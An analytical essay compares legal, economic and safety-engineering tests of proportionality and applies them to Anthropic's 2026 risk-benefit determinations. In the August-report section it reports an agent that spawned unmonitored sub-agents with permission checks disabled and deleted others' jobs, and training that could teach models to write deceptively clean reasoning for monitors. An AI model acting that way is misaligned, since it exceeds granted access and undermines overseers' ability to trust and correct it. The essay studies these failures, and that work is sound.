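# Weighing benefits against harms in decisions to deploy frontier AI models

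## What a claim that deployment is proportionate must show

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. A small number of companies build such models, and for each one somebody has to decide whether to deploy it, which means making it available to the public, to selected users or only to the company's own staff. A model that helps a chemist plan an experiment may also help a poisoner, and a model that millions of people consult every day may affect their judgement or moods in ways that testers did not foresee. Developers and regulators defend their decisions by saying that the benefits justify the risks, or that the safeguards are proportionate to the danger.

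Lawyers, economists and safety engineers used the language of proportionality long before AI, and each profession has its own account of what someone claiming it must prove. These accounts overlap considerably. They differ mostly when evidence is missing, as it usually is in decisions about frontier models.

### Who decides, and who bears the harm

In American aviation, a public regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, sets the limit on catastrophic risk. Failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Developers of frontier models largely set their own limits, and Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers apply these limits unevenly. Some stop a release when a model has a dangerous capability, while others strengthen its safeguards. The limits also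 tend to be based on what a model can do, which is only a proxy for how likely it is to hurt anyone and how badly.

A developer also chooses how to release a model, so a claim that one form of release is proportionate must compare it with the next most cautious form. Comparing it only with no release at all is too weak a test. A company that hosts the model itself and offers it through a website or programming interface can watch for misuse and cut off access. It can also start with a few customers and add more later. If it instead publishes the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone with enough hardware run a copy, it cannot take the copies back. Companies often use their most advanced systems internally before anyone outside sees them, and Ziosi and colleagues note that outsiders know far less about how companies make that decision than about public launches.

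The gains and losses fall on different people. The developer earns money and its users work faster, but an attacker could use AI-written code to lock the computers of a hospital that has never dealt with the developer. Economists call such an effect an externality, which Viscusi and Gayer (2016), in *Resisting Abuses of Benefit-Cost Analysis*, explain is a cost or benefit that falls on third parties and is not included in the price. Some harms are also easy to overlook. A tail risk is a very unlikely outcome that would do very large harm, such as an engineered pandemic. A diffuse harm is small or hard to trace for each person but large in total, and Ziosi and colleagues give manipulation and the erosion of trust as examples. They add that developers mostly accept or reject risks one at a time and seldom say how they add up.

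### The legal test

In law, proportionality is the requirement that a harm or burden be no greater than its purpose needs and justifies. European courts took the idea from German administrative law. British judges took their version largely from R v Oakes, a Canadian case of 1986, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013). When a public authority has interfered with somebody's rights, a court takes four questions in order:

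1. Legitimate aim: is the aim important enough to justify limiting a right?
2. Suitability: does the measure have a rational connection to the aim?
3. Necessity: could the authority have used a less intrusive measure without unacceptably compromising the aim?
4. Balance: does the harm to the people affected outweigh the importance of the aim, to the extent that the measure will actually advance it?

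The UK Supreme Court confirmed this four-part test in *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025), according to *The Supreme Court's judgment in Shvidler* (2025) on the legal blog Public Law for Everyone. In March 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine, the British government froze the worldwide assets of Mr Shvidler, a British citizen. It accepted that it had interfered with his rights and had to justify doing so. All five judges agreed that the aim of deterring Russian aggression was important. On suitability, the majority required only that the freeze, together with all the other sanctions, plausibly contribute to that aim, and accepted that it would send a signal to people close to the Russian elite. In weighing benefits against harms, they found the effects severe, but thought that a licensing scheme could cover the family's core needs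 and that sanctions often have to be severe to work. Lord Leggatt applied the same test and dissented, because he saw no rational connection between the freeze and its purpose and considered the measure oppressive.

So the test alone does not decide the outcome, but it does require the authority that interferes to justify the interference. It also requires the court to decide for itself whether the interference is lawful, rather than only check that the authority reasoned sensibly, although in this case the majority gave ministers wide latitude on national security.

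This test binds public authorities, so it would apply to a state that restricted a private developer, not to the developer itself. It is still a demanding standard by analogy. A developer that adopted it would have to state the release's aim, show that the release advances that aim, and explain why a narrower release would not serve it nearly as well. There is a limit to how hard anyone should press this last requirement. The American judge Harry Blackmun observed that a judge with any imagination can always think of something "a little less drastic", and Lord Reed, who set out the modern British version of the test in 2013, repeated the warning. Under the wording of the balance question, the developer could count only what this release contributes. If the aim is to cure diseases, the benefit is how much sooner cures arrive because the company released this model, in this form, now.

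### Costs, benefits and gross disproportion

An economist would use a cost-benefit analysis. The analyst lists every good and bad effect of each option, converts them into a common unit, usually money, multiplies each uncertain effect by its probability and prefers the option with the largest net value. Two law professors, Dai and Chang (2021), argue in *Cost-Benefit Reasoning Versus Proportionality* that this is a better way to balance than the legal test, even for judges. They say that people facing hard decisions tend to consider only some of the relevant factors, and that a procedure with fixed steps reinforces this tendency while a full list of pros and cons counteracts it. They consider putting numbers on the list helpful but optional. Anne Peters, in *A plea for proportionality*, answers that the steps are deliberately asymmetric because a right is a special protection, and whoever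 interferes with it must explain and justify the interference. She thinks assigning numbers to the interests at stake offers only a "sham-rationality".

Dai and Chang seem right that a release with many kinds of consequences needs a full list of them. Peters's worry matters when the entries are guesses, as they are for the largest harms. Rose-Ackerman (2011), in *Rethinking Regulatory Review*, wants to confine cost-benefit analysis to policies with limited effects over the short to medium run, because it is poorly suited to catastrophic and irreversible outcomes such as nuclear accidents. Ziosi and colleagues take much the same view of its use for frontier AI, and also point to harms that nobody can quantify.

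British safety law favours caution when weighing a risk against the burden of reducing it. An employer must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The phrase takes its meaning from Edwards v National Coal Board, a 1949 case about the roof and sides of a road in a mine. The Court of Appeal held that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it (in money, time or trouble), and may omit the safety measure only by showing a "gross disproportion" between them. Staff guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, contrasts this with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which one adopts a measure only if its benefits outweigh its costs. Under ALARP, according to the guidance, *ALARP "at a glance"*, one must adopt the measure unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Spending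 £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously would not.

HSE has no formula for cases between these extremes. It reports that its nuclear inspectors start from the rule of thumb that costs may be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public and ten times for high ones. An employer cannot argue that it is unable to afford a measure. It also cannot justify a practice just by showing that its competitors do the same, because, as HSE warns, a whole industry may follow a bad practice. In a later case, Baker, Lord Mance criticised the gross disproportion test, saying that it puts "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute, as the trade publication SHP reported.

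HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* illustrates how the method treats rare disasters with the example of a chemical plant explosion that would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. HSE values that harm at about £37 million. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year and the plant will run for 25 years, so the expected benefit of eliminating the risk is £9,283. Even with a disproportion factor of ten, the company need spend no more than about £93,000. If the true probability is ten times higher, that limit is ten times higher too, and HSE notes that uncertainty is generally greatest for less likely but more damaging events.

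### Acting before the evidence is in

The precautionary principle is meant for cases where nobody can give a trustworthy rate of harm. It allows authorities to act against a suspected danger before scientists have settled how likely or serious it is. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) describes something milder than the licence to ban that people sometimes take the principle for. In announcing it, the Commission said that precautionary measures should be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, and that authorities should examine the potential benefits and costs of acting and of not acting, then review the measures as new data arrive.

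It also matters who must produce the data. In Europe, consumers usually have to show that a product is dangerous, except for medicines, pesticides and food additives. Under the precautionary principle, authorities may require the producer to prove that a product is not dangerous, but only case by case (EUR-Lex, *The precautionary principle*). The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2015) found no universally accepted definition of the principle and no agreed method for deciding when to apply it.

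### An invented release decision

Suppose a developer can release a model either to everyone or only to vetted users. The figures below are invented, and all use the same unit of value.

| | Full release | Restricted release |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 100 | 80 |
| Expected loss from a catastrophe of 5,000 | 1% × 5,000 = 50 | 0.2% × 5,000 = 10 |
| Diffuse harm | 15 | 12 |
| Net value | 35 | 58 |

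Both options pass a cost-benefit test against no release, so a developer that stopped there could truthfully say that the benefits of full release outweigh its risks. But compared with the other option, full release adds 20 in benefit and 43 in harm, of which 40 comes from the greater chance of catastrophe and 3 from diffuse harm. Comparing benefits alone would reverse the ranking and favor full release, 100 to 80.

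The ranking here depends on the catastrophe. Restricted release still leads by 70 to 50 if the diffuse harm is left out, but full release leads by 85 to 68 if the catastrophe is left out. A lower estimate of the catastrophe's probability could also change the ranking. If the analyst has overestimated that probability by the same factor for both options, they tie when the chance under full release is 0.425% instead of 1%. Forecasters would struggle to distinguish between those two figures for an event that has never happened.

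Cost-benefit analysis and ALARP both support restricting this release, since the restriction sacrifices 20 and averts 43. They can differ on whether to withhold the model entirely, which would sacrifice the remaining 80 to avert the remaining 22, a ratio of about 3.6. An economist would reject that trade. Under ALARP, the ratio exceeds the factor of two for low public risks but is well within the factor of ten for high ones, so an inspector who thought the risk high could in principle call for no release. HSE has a rare exception for this situation. If the very essence of a business depends on an option, the inspector cannot reject that option so as to stop the business, and can only ask how to make it safer.

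If a court applied the legal test, the result would depend on how the aim was worded. If the developer's aim is to benefit the public, an option that keeps four fifths of the benefit may well be good enough, and full release fails the necessity question. If its aim is to give everybody access to the model, no restricted release can achieve that, so the necessity question can't rule out full release. Somebody who invoked precaution might refuse to accept the 1% and 0.2% figures, and hold back both releases until the developer had evidence for them.

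### Two meanings of "proportionate"

Much of the confusion arises because people use "proportionate" for two different comparisons. One keeps safeguards in proportion to risk. It limits what a company has to spend or give up for safety, and so protects whoever would bear that burden. EU law has long used the word this way. In Fedesa, a 1990 case about selling hormones for use in farming, the European Court of Justice held that authorities must choose the least onerous of the appropriate measures, as UK Human Rights Blog recounts. The other comparison keeps risk in proportion to benefit, protecting the people who would bear the harm by limiting what a company may release.

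In the invented example, both meanings of "proportionate" lead to the same decision when the figures are complete, because the restriction forgoes 20 of benefit and averts 43 of harm. If nobody can establish the chance of catastrophe, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. A regulator that must keep safeguards in proportion to risk has to show that the restriction would avert more than 20 of harm. It cannot, so full release goes ahead. A developer that must keep risk in proportion to benefit has to show that the wider release would add less than 20 of harm. It cannot do that either, so the release stays restricted.

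Under ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), an inspector compares a safeguard with a risk, as a company does when it objects to excessive spending on safety, but the employer has to prove that the safeguard costs too much. Lawmakers can therefore assign the burden of proof separately from the comparison. When nobody has explicitly assigned it, as with a voluntary company policy, who bears it tends to depend on the choice of wording.

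A developer's claim that its safeguards are proportionate also doesn't establish that the remaining risk is worth taking. The developer may measure that risk as absolute risk, the full risk the model poses after safeguards, or only as marginal risk, the part the model adds to the risk from other available models. The usual documents cover only parts of the question. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A developer can make that argument without listing any benefits. In an impact assessment, officials compare the costs and benefits of a proposed rule and its alternatives, but they do so to decide on regulation, not on the deployment of a particular model.

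### Why one side might count for less

Asymmetric accounting means counting one side of a decision more fully than the other, or holding it to an easier standard of proof. The hypothesis is that developers and regulators of frontier AI count the benefits of release in full but give too little weight to diffuse harms and tail risks. This imbalance could have several causes, none of which requires bad faith.

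An assessment can count subscriptions and hours of saved work while treating effects without a figure, such as a slow loss of trust, as zero. *In New Articles, Member Scholars Highlight Costs of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Stevens, 2022), written on behalf of an advocacy group, complains that policymakers cannot fully account for effects that are hard to measure in dollars. The complaint covers both costs and benefits, but for frontier models the effect that lacks a number is more often a harm. Companies test mainly for dangerous capabilities, and Ziosi and colleagues point out that performance tests do not reveal risks to fundamental rights.

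People may also be insensitive to scale. A harm to a million users may trouble a decision-maker hardly more than the same harm to a thousand, and "very unlikely" can mean anything from one in a hundred to one in a million. The evidence from workplace safety supports only half of the hypothesis. The UK's Health and Safety Executive judges that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one person each, and it wants employers to reflect this when they decide what is grossly disproportionate. That would give diffuse harms less weight and catastrophes more, at least once people can picture them.

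The person deciding also has an interest in the outcome. In the invented example, a developer receives much of the 100 but bears only part of the 50 and the 15. Even honest employees of such a company can find the case for release easier to see, and can scrutinize the evidence against it more closely than the evidence for it.

The opposite hypothesis is that cautious bodies undercount the benefits they prevent. An official who lets a harmful product through will hear about it, whereas people whom a withheld product would have helped seldom learn of their loss. Some official methods also leave out some of these benefits. An analyst who follows the HSE checklist counts every reduction in risk to workers, the public and the wider community, but counts costs only if the employer bears them. If ordinary users would have received 15 of the 20 in benefits that restricted release gives up, the analyst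 would record a loss of 5. The omission matters little in a factory, where a guard on a machine barely affects outsiders. For a model with a hundred million potential users, the omitted loss could be the largest item in the comparison. Dai and Chang see a similar bias in the legal test, where judges weigh a "right" against mere "public welfare" even when that welfare is other people's health and lives, as in a pandemic.

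Either hypothesis could be true of some decision-makers and not others. An omission also matters little unless it is large enough to change the ranking. In the invented example, omitting the catastrophe changes the ranking, but omitting the diffuse harm does not. The reverse could easily be true for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of daily users and little ability in biology.

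## Anthropic's risk-benefit determinations of February and August 2026

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, concluded twice in 2026 that the benefits of its work justify the risks, and published its reasoning each time. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, requires these conclusions, called risk-benefit determinations. Until February 2026, the policy's only test was whether the models were safe enough.

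### From a safety promise to a weighing of benefits

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dates from September 2023. In its October 2024 revision, Anthropic restated a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, describes the earlier commitment as a promise to reduce the absolute risk of Anthropic's models to acceptable levels, whether or not other developers did the same.

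Version 3.0 dropped that promise on February 24, 2026. Anthropic now lists the measures it plans to take whatever anyone else does, and separately lists those it thinks the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. It says it cannot commit to the second list on its own. Version 3.0 also replaced the fixed limit with the Risk Report. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish its evidence on its models' capabilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk, and must explain "whether, and if so why" it believes that benefits justify the risk.

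The change matters most for a model that is both very useful and very dangerous. Under the old promise, Anthropic could not deploy such a model without making it safe enough, however useful it was. Under the new policy, a large enough benefit can justify a large risk, and outside a few special cases no level of risk rules out deployment by itself.

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem, in which restraint by one party achieves little unless others join in. The total risk of an AI catastrophe depends on every developer. If one paused to build safeguards while the rest went ahead without them, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models, which could leave the world less safe. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

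The strength of this argument depends on how rivals respond to restraint, and Anthropic's own history offers mixed evidence. In its post on the rewrite, Anthropic credits the earlier policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months. So a firm promise did influence competitors, but writing a framework is much easier for them than stopping work. Anthropic also retained a few conditional promises. Under one of them, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. But it expects that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell whether such a condition holds.

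The objection is that Anthropic broke a commitment. A promise to meet a safety standard regardless of what others do is tested only when others do less, and Anthropic withdrew this one before that happened. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, makes a similar argument about the policy's thresholds, the levels of capability that call for stronger measures. He wants companies to honour them even when they seem not to matter in a particular case, because "that is what commitments are for". He accepts that a company may loosen a rule on good evidence, but thinks the bar for doing so should be much higher than it is, especially when a model is about to cross a threshold.

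In February, Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons was a model that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced group to make them. Since May it has been a model that can "functionally substitute" for the rare experts the group would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic says the new wording better tracks the threat it worries about. By August the company was reporting that its models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It would have been much harder to say both under the February wording. Anthropic also revised its threshold for automated AI research in April and again on July 8, a week before the August report's cutoff date for models.

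The collective-action argument and this objection can both be right. Anthropic may have been right that its old promise would do harm in a race, and it published the change with its reasons. But it gave up a promise that people outside the company could have held it to, which makes its remaining conditional promises less believable.

### Who makes the determination

Anthropic specialists draft a Risk Report, and other employees criticise the draft. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will develop or deploy. After deciding, they tell the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to keep the company to its public mission.

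The procedure is stricter when Anthropic relies on marginal risk. If it finds that the absolute risk from the whole industry is high, and justifies going ahead partly by the smallness of its own contribution, it must cover four more topics:

1. How do its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors?
2. How did that comparison affect the risk assessment?
3. What are the benefits, if any, of keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier, including for its safety research and policy work?
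4. What has it done to warn the public and to encourage regulation?

If the marginal argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. Anthropic has thus put its strictest controls on the argument most open to abuse. But the policy requires a separate analysis of benefits only in this case. When a risk is higher than "low" and the company does not appeal to its competitors' behaviour, it must still explain why the benefits justify the risk, but it can choose how thoroughly to do so.

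The determination also doesn't have to come before a release. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on a schedule, not with each new model. If it launches a significantly more capable model between two reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks but need not analyse its benefits.

### The February balance

Anthropic's *Risk Report: February 2026* covers the company's activities as a whole, though most of the analysis concerns Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time. It assesses risk using four threat models, or specific ways AI might contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by an AI model inside a powerful organization "very low but not negligible", and gave the same rating to the risk of people with few resources making known types of chemical or biological weapons. It rated the risk from automated research, which could speed up technology faster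 than societies can adapt, as "very low". According to METR's outside evaluation, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that rating rested primarily on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic rated the risk from novel chemical or biological weapons highest, as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

Anthropic discusses the benefits in about four pages of section 6.2, limiting itself to the good it can do beyond what the industry would do anyway. It says being at the frontier lets it put extra effort into especially beneficial uses such as medicine, develop safety practices that competitors can feasibly copy, and inform the public and governments with credibility it would otherwise lack. The examples include discounts of 70–75% for nonprofits, tools that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous 28 days, published methods for testing and training models, and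 advice to lawmakers on export controls and two California AI bills.

This is a stricter standard than Anthropic had to use. It could have counted the hours Claude saved programmers but left them out, presumably because programmers without Claude would use a rival's model. However, it does not say how large the benefits it does count are. The number of scientists who used a tool does not show how much sooner a disease will have a treatment.

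Section 6.1, on acceleration, comes between the risks and the benefits. Anthropic concedes that it may help other developers build powerful models sooner, and that they may not have safeguards as good as its own. Competitors can train their models on Claude's outputs, a practice called distillation, which breaks Anthropic's terms of service. They can also learn from leaks or work out from Anthropic's models which methods succeed. Anthropic's commercial success also attracts investment to the whole industry, and its orders for computing power encourage suppliers to build more.

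Anthropic says it isn't obvious whether accelerating AI progress raises or lowers risk overall, or whether it does more good than harm. Faster progress leaves less time to study models that are capable enough to be informative but not yet dangerous, and less time for governments to regulate. It might also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states, or bring about advanced AI while computing hardware is still scarce enough to slow a sudden leap. Anthropic calls acceleration a meaningful caveat to its findings of low risk.

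The determination itself, Section 6.3, is two sentences long. In the first, Anthropic states that the risk from each priority threat model is low, with acceleration as a "difficult-to-analyze caveat". In the second, it states that its development and deployment to date "pass a societal cost-benefit test" because they keep the company in a position to do potentially beneficial things. The second sentence begins with "while" but has no contrasting clause. In the executive summary, Anthropic repeats the conclusion without the "while" or the caveat about acceleration.

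The caveat is too important to drop, as a little algebra makes clear. Let *B* be the good that Anthropic does by being at the frontier, *R* the expected harm from its own models, and *A* the net harm from speeding up everybody else, which is negative if acceleration turns out to be good. The company passes the test if

*B* > *R* + *A*.

Anthropic argues that *R* is low and *B* is positive, but says that even the sign of *A* is unclear. The inequality doesn't follow from those premises unless *A* is also small compared with *B* or probably negative. Anthropic lists considerations on each side without defending either claim. There is little reason to expect *A* to be small, because the collective-action argument for version 3 of the policy assumes that one frontier developer's actions matter a good deal to the others.

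Even *R* is less settled than the word "low" suggests. If it meant, for example, a one-in-ten-thousand chance each year of an event that kills ten million people, most people would call that chance low, but the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year. A discount for nonprofits would not obviously outweigh that. Anthropic says in a footnote that it sometimes estimates expected damages when choosing which threats to study, and at other times reasons informally. It gives the ratings themselves in words, so readers cannot subtract them from the benefits it lists.

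### What stayed off the scales

In section 7.1, Anthropic says it looks for threats that combine large potential damage with high likelihood, involve a clear role for AI, and are plausible given historical experience. It gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless it has specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern. This is a sensible way to filter out far-fetched scenarios, but it needs care with tail risks, which have few historical precedents.

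The same section lists many harms that Anthropic studies elsewhere but leaves out of the determination: suicide and self-harm, the encouragement of users' delusions, political bias, child safety, cyberattacks, lost jobs, and sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Anthropic says that concentrating on a few risks produces more robust safeguards and analysis than spreading its effort over many. Mowshowitz finds the exclusion of cyber risks odd, although he understands the argument that they are not catastrophic enough by themselves.

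Anthropic counts work on some of the excluded subjects as a benefit. The practices it hopes other companies will copy include ways to improve its products' effect on users' well-being, and it also takes credit for research on what AI could do to the job market. However, it does not count harm to users' well-being or the loss of jobs on the risk side. Slightly reducing one of these harms therefore improves the balance, even though the harm itself was never counted. This is a clear case of asymmetric accounting, and it could arise simply because one team lists risks under a narrow definition and another lists achievements under a broad one.

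Anthropic could defend leaving out job losses with an argument it doesn't make. It counts only benefits that go beyond the industry's, and if a rival's model would have replaced the same workers, Anthropic's own contribution to the job losses may be small. The argument is weaker for delusions and sycophancy, because these depend heavily on how each company trains its model.

The determination also omits large benefits. Anthropic's separate *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes how the World Health Organization's Africa office used Claude to cut the time for a report on an Ebola outbreak from up to a day to under an hour, and how security specialists used it to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. These examples are better evidence of benefit than most of section 6.2. Anthropic has also listed more harms elsewhere. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors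 include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of the 335 pages in the company's October 2026 filing to sell shares cover risk factors, which range from catastrophic misuse to cyberattacks and dangerous misinformation. The filing concerns harm to shareholders, so its list could not simply be copied into an assessment of benefits and harms to society, but Anthropic evidently can catalogue a wide range of harms when securities law requires it.

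### What changed in August

Anthropic's *Risk Report: August 2026* covers its models as of July 15. The company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings (the risk that its models pursue harmful aims of their own) from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026), it also retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after discovering that some traffic had gone without safety filters for eleven months. Mowshowitz reports that the lapse involved about 50,000 people working for a contractor and 133 million exchanges. The February determination had therefore relied on a safeguard that was partly switched off. No rating rose above "low".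 METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The weighing of benefits against harms moved to section 5, which Mowshowitz goes through in detail. Anthropic again begins with acceleration. It now says more about distillation attacks, which it defines as the systematic and unauthorized extraction of a model's outputs to train another model, by getting around controls such as regional restrictions. The worry is that a copy may have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. Mowshowitz thinks the admission should have consequences. He adds that Anthropic's success makes rivals, especially OpenAI, push harder because they are behind. He also complains that Anthropic concedes a version of his objections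 at several points without changing its conclusions.

Anthropic added an account of its own safety failures. In one case, an employee whose AI use nobody was monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent launched other agents with permission checks turned off and no monitoring, and staff found out because it deleted other people's jobs. In another case, training rewards accidentally depended on the models' written reasoning, which staff read to detect bad intentions. A model trained this way may learn to write reasoning that looks good. Anthropic estimated that the error affected 0.2% of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.1% for Claude Mythos Preview. A low risk rating depends partly on safeguards working as described, so evidence that they sometimes fail belongs in the weighing of risks and benefits.

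Many of the benefits Anthropic cited in February were tools, research and discounts. In August it put more weight on its conduct, including its delay of Mythos Preview's general release, its refusal to allow certain uses in surveillance and autonomous weapons, and its support for state laws on AI safety. Restraint is an odd benefit to weigh against risk, because a company that builds a dangerous model and holds it back leaves the world better off only if somebody less careful would otherwise have built it first. The argument therefore returns to acceleration and to what competitors would have done.

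| | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks weighed | Sabotage, automated research, known and novel chemical or biological weapons | The same areas, with a higher rating for misalignment |
| Benefits weighed | Beneficial uses, safety practices that others can copy, public information | More emphasis on restraint, legislation and openness |
| Acceleration of rivals | Sign and size unclear | Admitted again, with more on distillation |
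| Safety failures | No separate section | A sample of the company's own failures |
| Conclusion | Passes a cost-benefit test | Passes a cost-benefit test |

Anthropic also disclosed an internal system it calls Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than its best released model, and said it did not plan to release it. Internal use still carries risks of sabotage and theft. Without a release, the public can benefit only through what Anthropic does with the research that Model 2 speeds up.

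### The four questions of the legal test

Applying the courts' proportionality test by analogy shows which parts of Anthropic's argument are missing. The aim in both reports is legitimate if it is to make AI safer and more beneficial. Anthropic treats being at the frontier as a means to that end, and said in February that it would not preserve that position regardless of the consequences. If Anthropic had made staying at the frontier the aim, hardly any risk short of catastrophe could have counted against it.

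A court assessing suitability as leniently as the majority in *Shvidler* would ask only whether being at the frontier plausibly contributes to the aim. It probably does, since competitors adopted similar frameworks and outsiders use the published tools. A judge as demanding as Lord Leggatt might reply that being at the frontier may also hasten the danger, so its connection to reducing that danger has not been established. On either view, the answer depends on whether being at the frontier hastens the danger.

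Both determinations are weakest on necessity. In February Anthropic compared its present course with no longer being a frontier company, but it could also have considered releasing models more slowly, offering the strongest ones only to vetted users, or filtering more requests about biology. It considered such an option once, in section 5.5, where it weighed stronger protection from novel weapons against the harm to beneficial life-sciences research. Anthropic found it unclear whether any way of making the risk very low would pass a societal cost-benefit test, and it promised to keep assessing the question. The mitigation it listed at the time for this threat, which had the highest rating of the four threats, was continued monitoring of its models' capabilities.

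By August the company had taken two intermediate courses by delaying the general release of Mythos Preview and deciding to keep Model 2 internal. Yet in Mowshowitz's account, the conclusion is still about continued AI development in general, with no estimate of the benefits a more cautious course would have given up or the harms it would have prevented.

The balance question credits a measure only with its own contribution, whereas Anthropic weighs the risks of its models against the good done by the entire company. A testing tool that Anthropic has already published doesn't become more valuable when the company deploys another model, but it can help to justify that deployment in a determination about the company as a whole. A single model can fail such a test only if it is dangerous enough to outweigh everything else the company does.

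### How much balancing a low risk needs

Anthropic has a reasonable answer to much of this. In February it wrote that its account of benefits may become "more load-bearing" if risks rise, and that it may then go into more detail. If the risks are low, a company doesn't need to calculate the benefits precisely. The narrow scope also let the February report cover its four threat models in depth, over more than 70 pages. A survey of every harm from lost jobs to political bias would have covered each one in much less depth.

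Both points support a more modest conclusion than the one Anthropic drew. Finding that four catastrophic risks are low supports only that claim. To say that its work passes a *societal* test, Anthropic would have to include the other effects on society, at least roughly. The appeal to low risk also covers only the direct risks, not acceleration, and Anthropic hasn't said what level of risk would make the fuller analysis necessary. Between February and August its ratings rose and it found failures in its safeguards, but its conclusion stayed the same. That may be correct if the benefits far exceed the risks, but nobody can tell how wide the margin is without estimating the size of both.

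Publishing the Risk Reports has worked better as a defence. Mowshowitz was sceptical of them at first but now calls himself a big fan, because Anthropic revealed alarming and embarrassing facts that it had no obligation to disclose. Without the reports, neither he nor the outside evaluators could have made their criticisms.

He is blunter about the determination itself, writing "Obviously they cannot be objective about this", though he can see both sides of the argument. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the public should bear a risk from which their company earns its revenue, and in 2026 that company was preparing to sell its shares. Anthropic's policy requires that an external reviewing organization and the individuals who carry out the review have no financial interest in Anthropic, but it sets no such condition for the two people who make the decision.

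The form of the determinations also fits poorly with Amodei's own view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is a throw of the dice with fixed odds. He argues that because developers can change the size of the risks, the question is how to build AI as well as whether to. A pass-or-fail cost-benefit test addresses only whether to build it, and to decide how, Anthropic would have to compare its options.

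Outsiders have so far had limited power to press the point. An external review is compulsory only if a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the report omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request one since April but had not done so for the August report. Anthropic did engage METR. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the terms at first allowed Anthropic to veto or redact the review, though it redacted nothing. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that every frontier developer should engage an independent evaluator to publish a review of its risk reports. Anthropic's own policy does not include benefits in its list of what such a reviewer should examine. The list covers whether there is enough information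 to assess the risks, how good the reasoning is, where the reviewer disagrees, and how the company could reduce the risks further.

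## An unlikely pandemic in numbers

Anthropic's February report rated the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons "low", the highest rating it gave any risk. "Novel" means engineered to be worse than anything seen so far, including natural pandemics. Anthropic argued that a catastrophe would require a well-resourced group to attempt such a weapon, succeed, and then release it deliberately or by accident. It called each step plausible and the whole sequence "highly unlikely", but gave no numbers. In August it added some numbers for biological weapons, so outsiders can redo part of the calculation behind the "low" rating.

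### Three steps and a missing number

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated a 1–10% chance that each threat actor makes an attempt, and a 1–10% chance that an attempt produces something much worse than COVID-19. It estimated a 5–20% chance per decade that a finished weapon is used, mostly on purpose. Its totals range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, and it considers 1 in 50 the high end.

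Multiplying the three steps gives smaller figures:

- Low end: 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.000005, or 1 in 200,000
- High end: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002, or 1 in 500

Both figures are a tenth of the totals, so the calculation seems to assume ten actors, though Mowshowitz gives no number and asks how many there are supposed to be. The total grows almost in proportion to the number of actors. Thirty actors would raise the high end from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 17, and AI could add actors by reducing the money and staff that a weapons programme needs.

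He also asks how many attempts each actor can make. If an actor at the top of the range could try three times, with an independent 10% chance each time, its chance of succeeding at least once would be 27%. With ten such actors, the total would be about 1 in 18 per decade.

### Total risk or added risk

The three steps describe a catastrophe from start to finish, and the calculation doesn't subtract the risk that would exist without capable AI models. The result therefore appears to be the total risk of an engineered pandemic of this kind, whereas a risk-benefit determination requires an estimate of the risk that AI adds.

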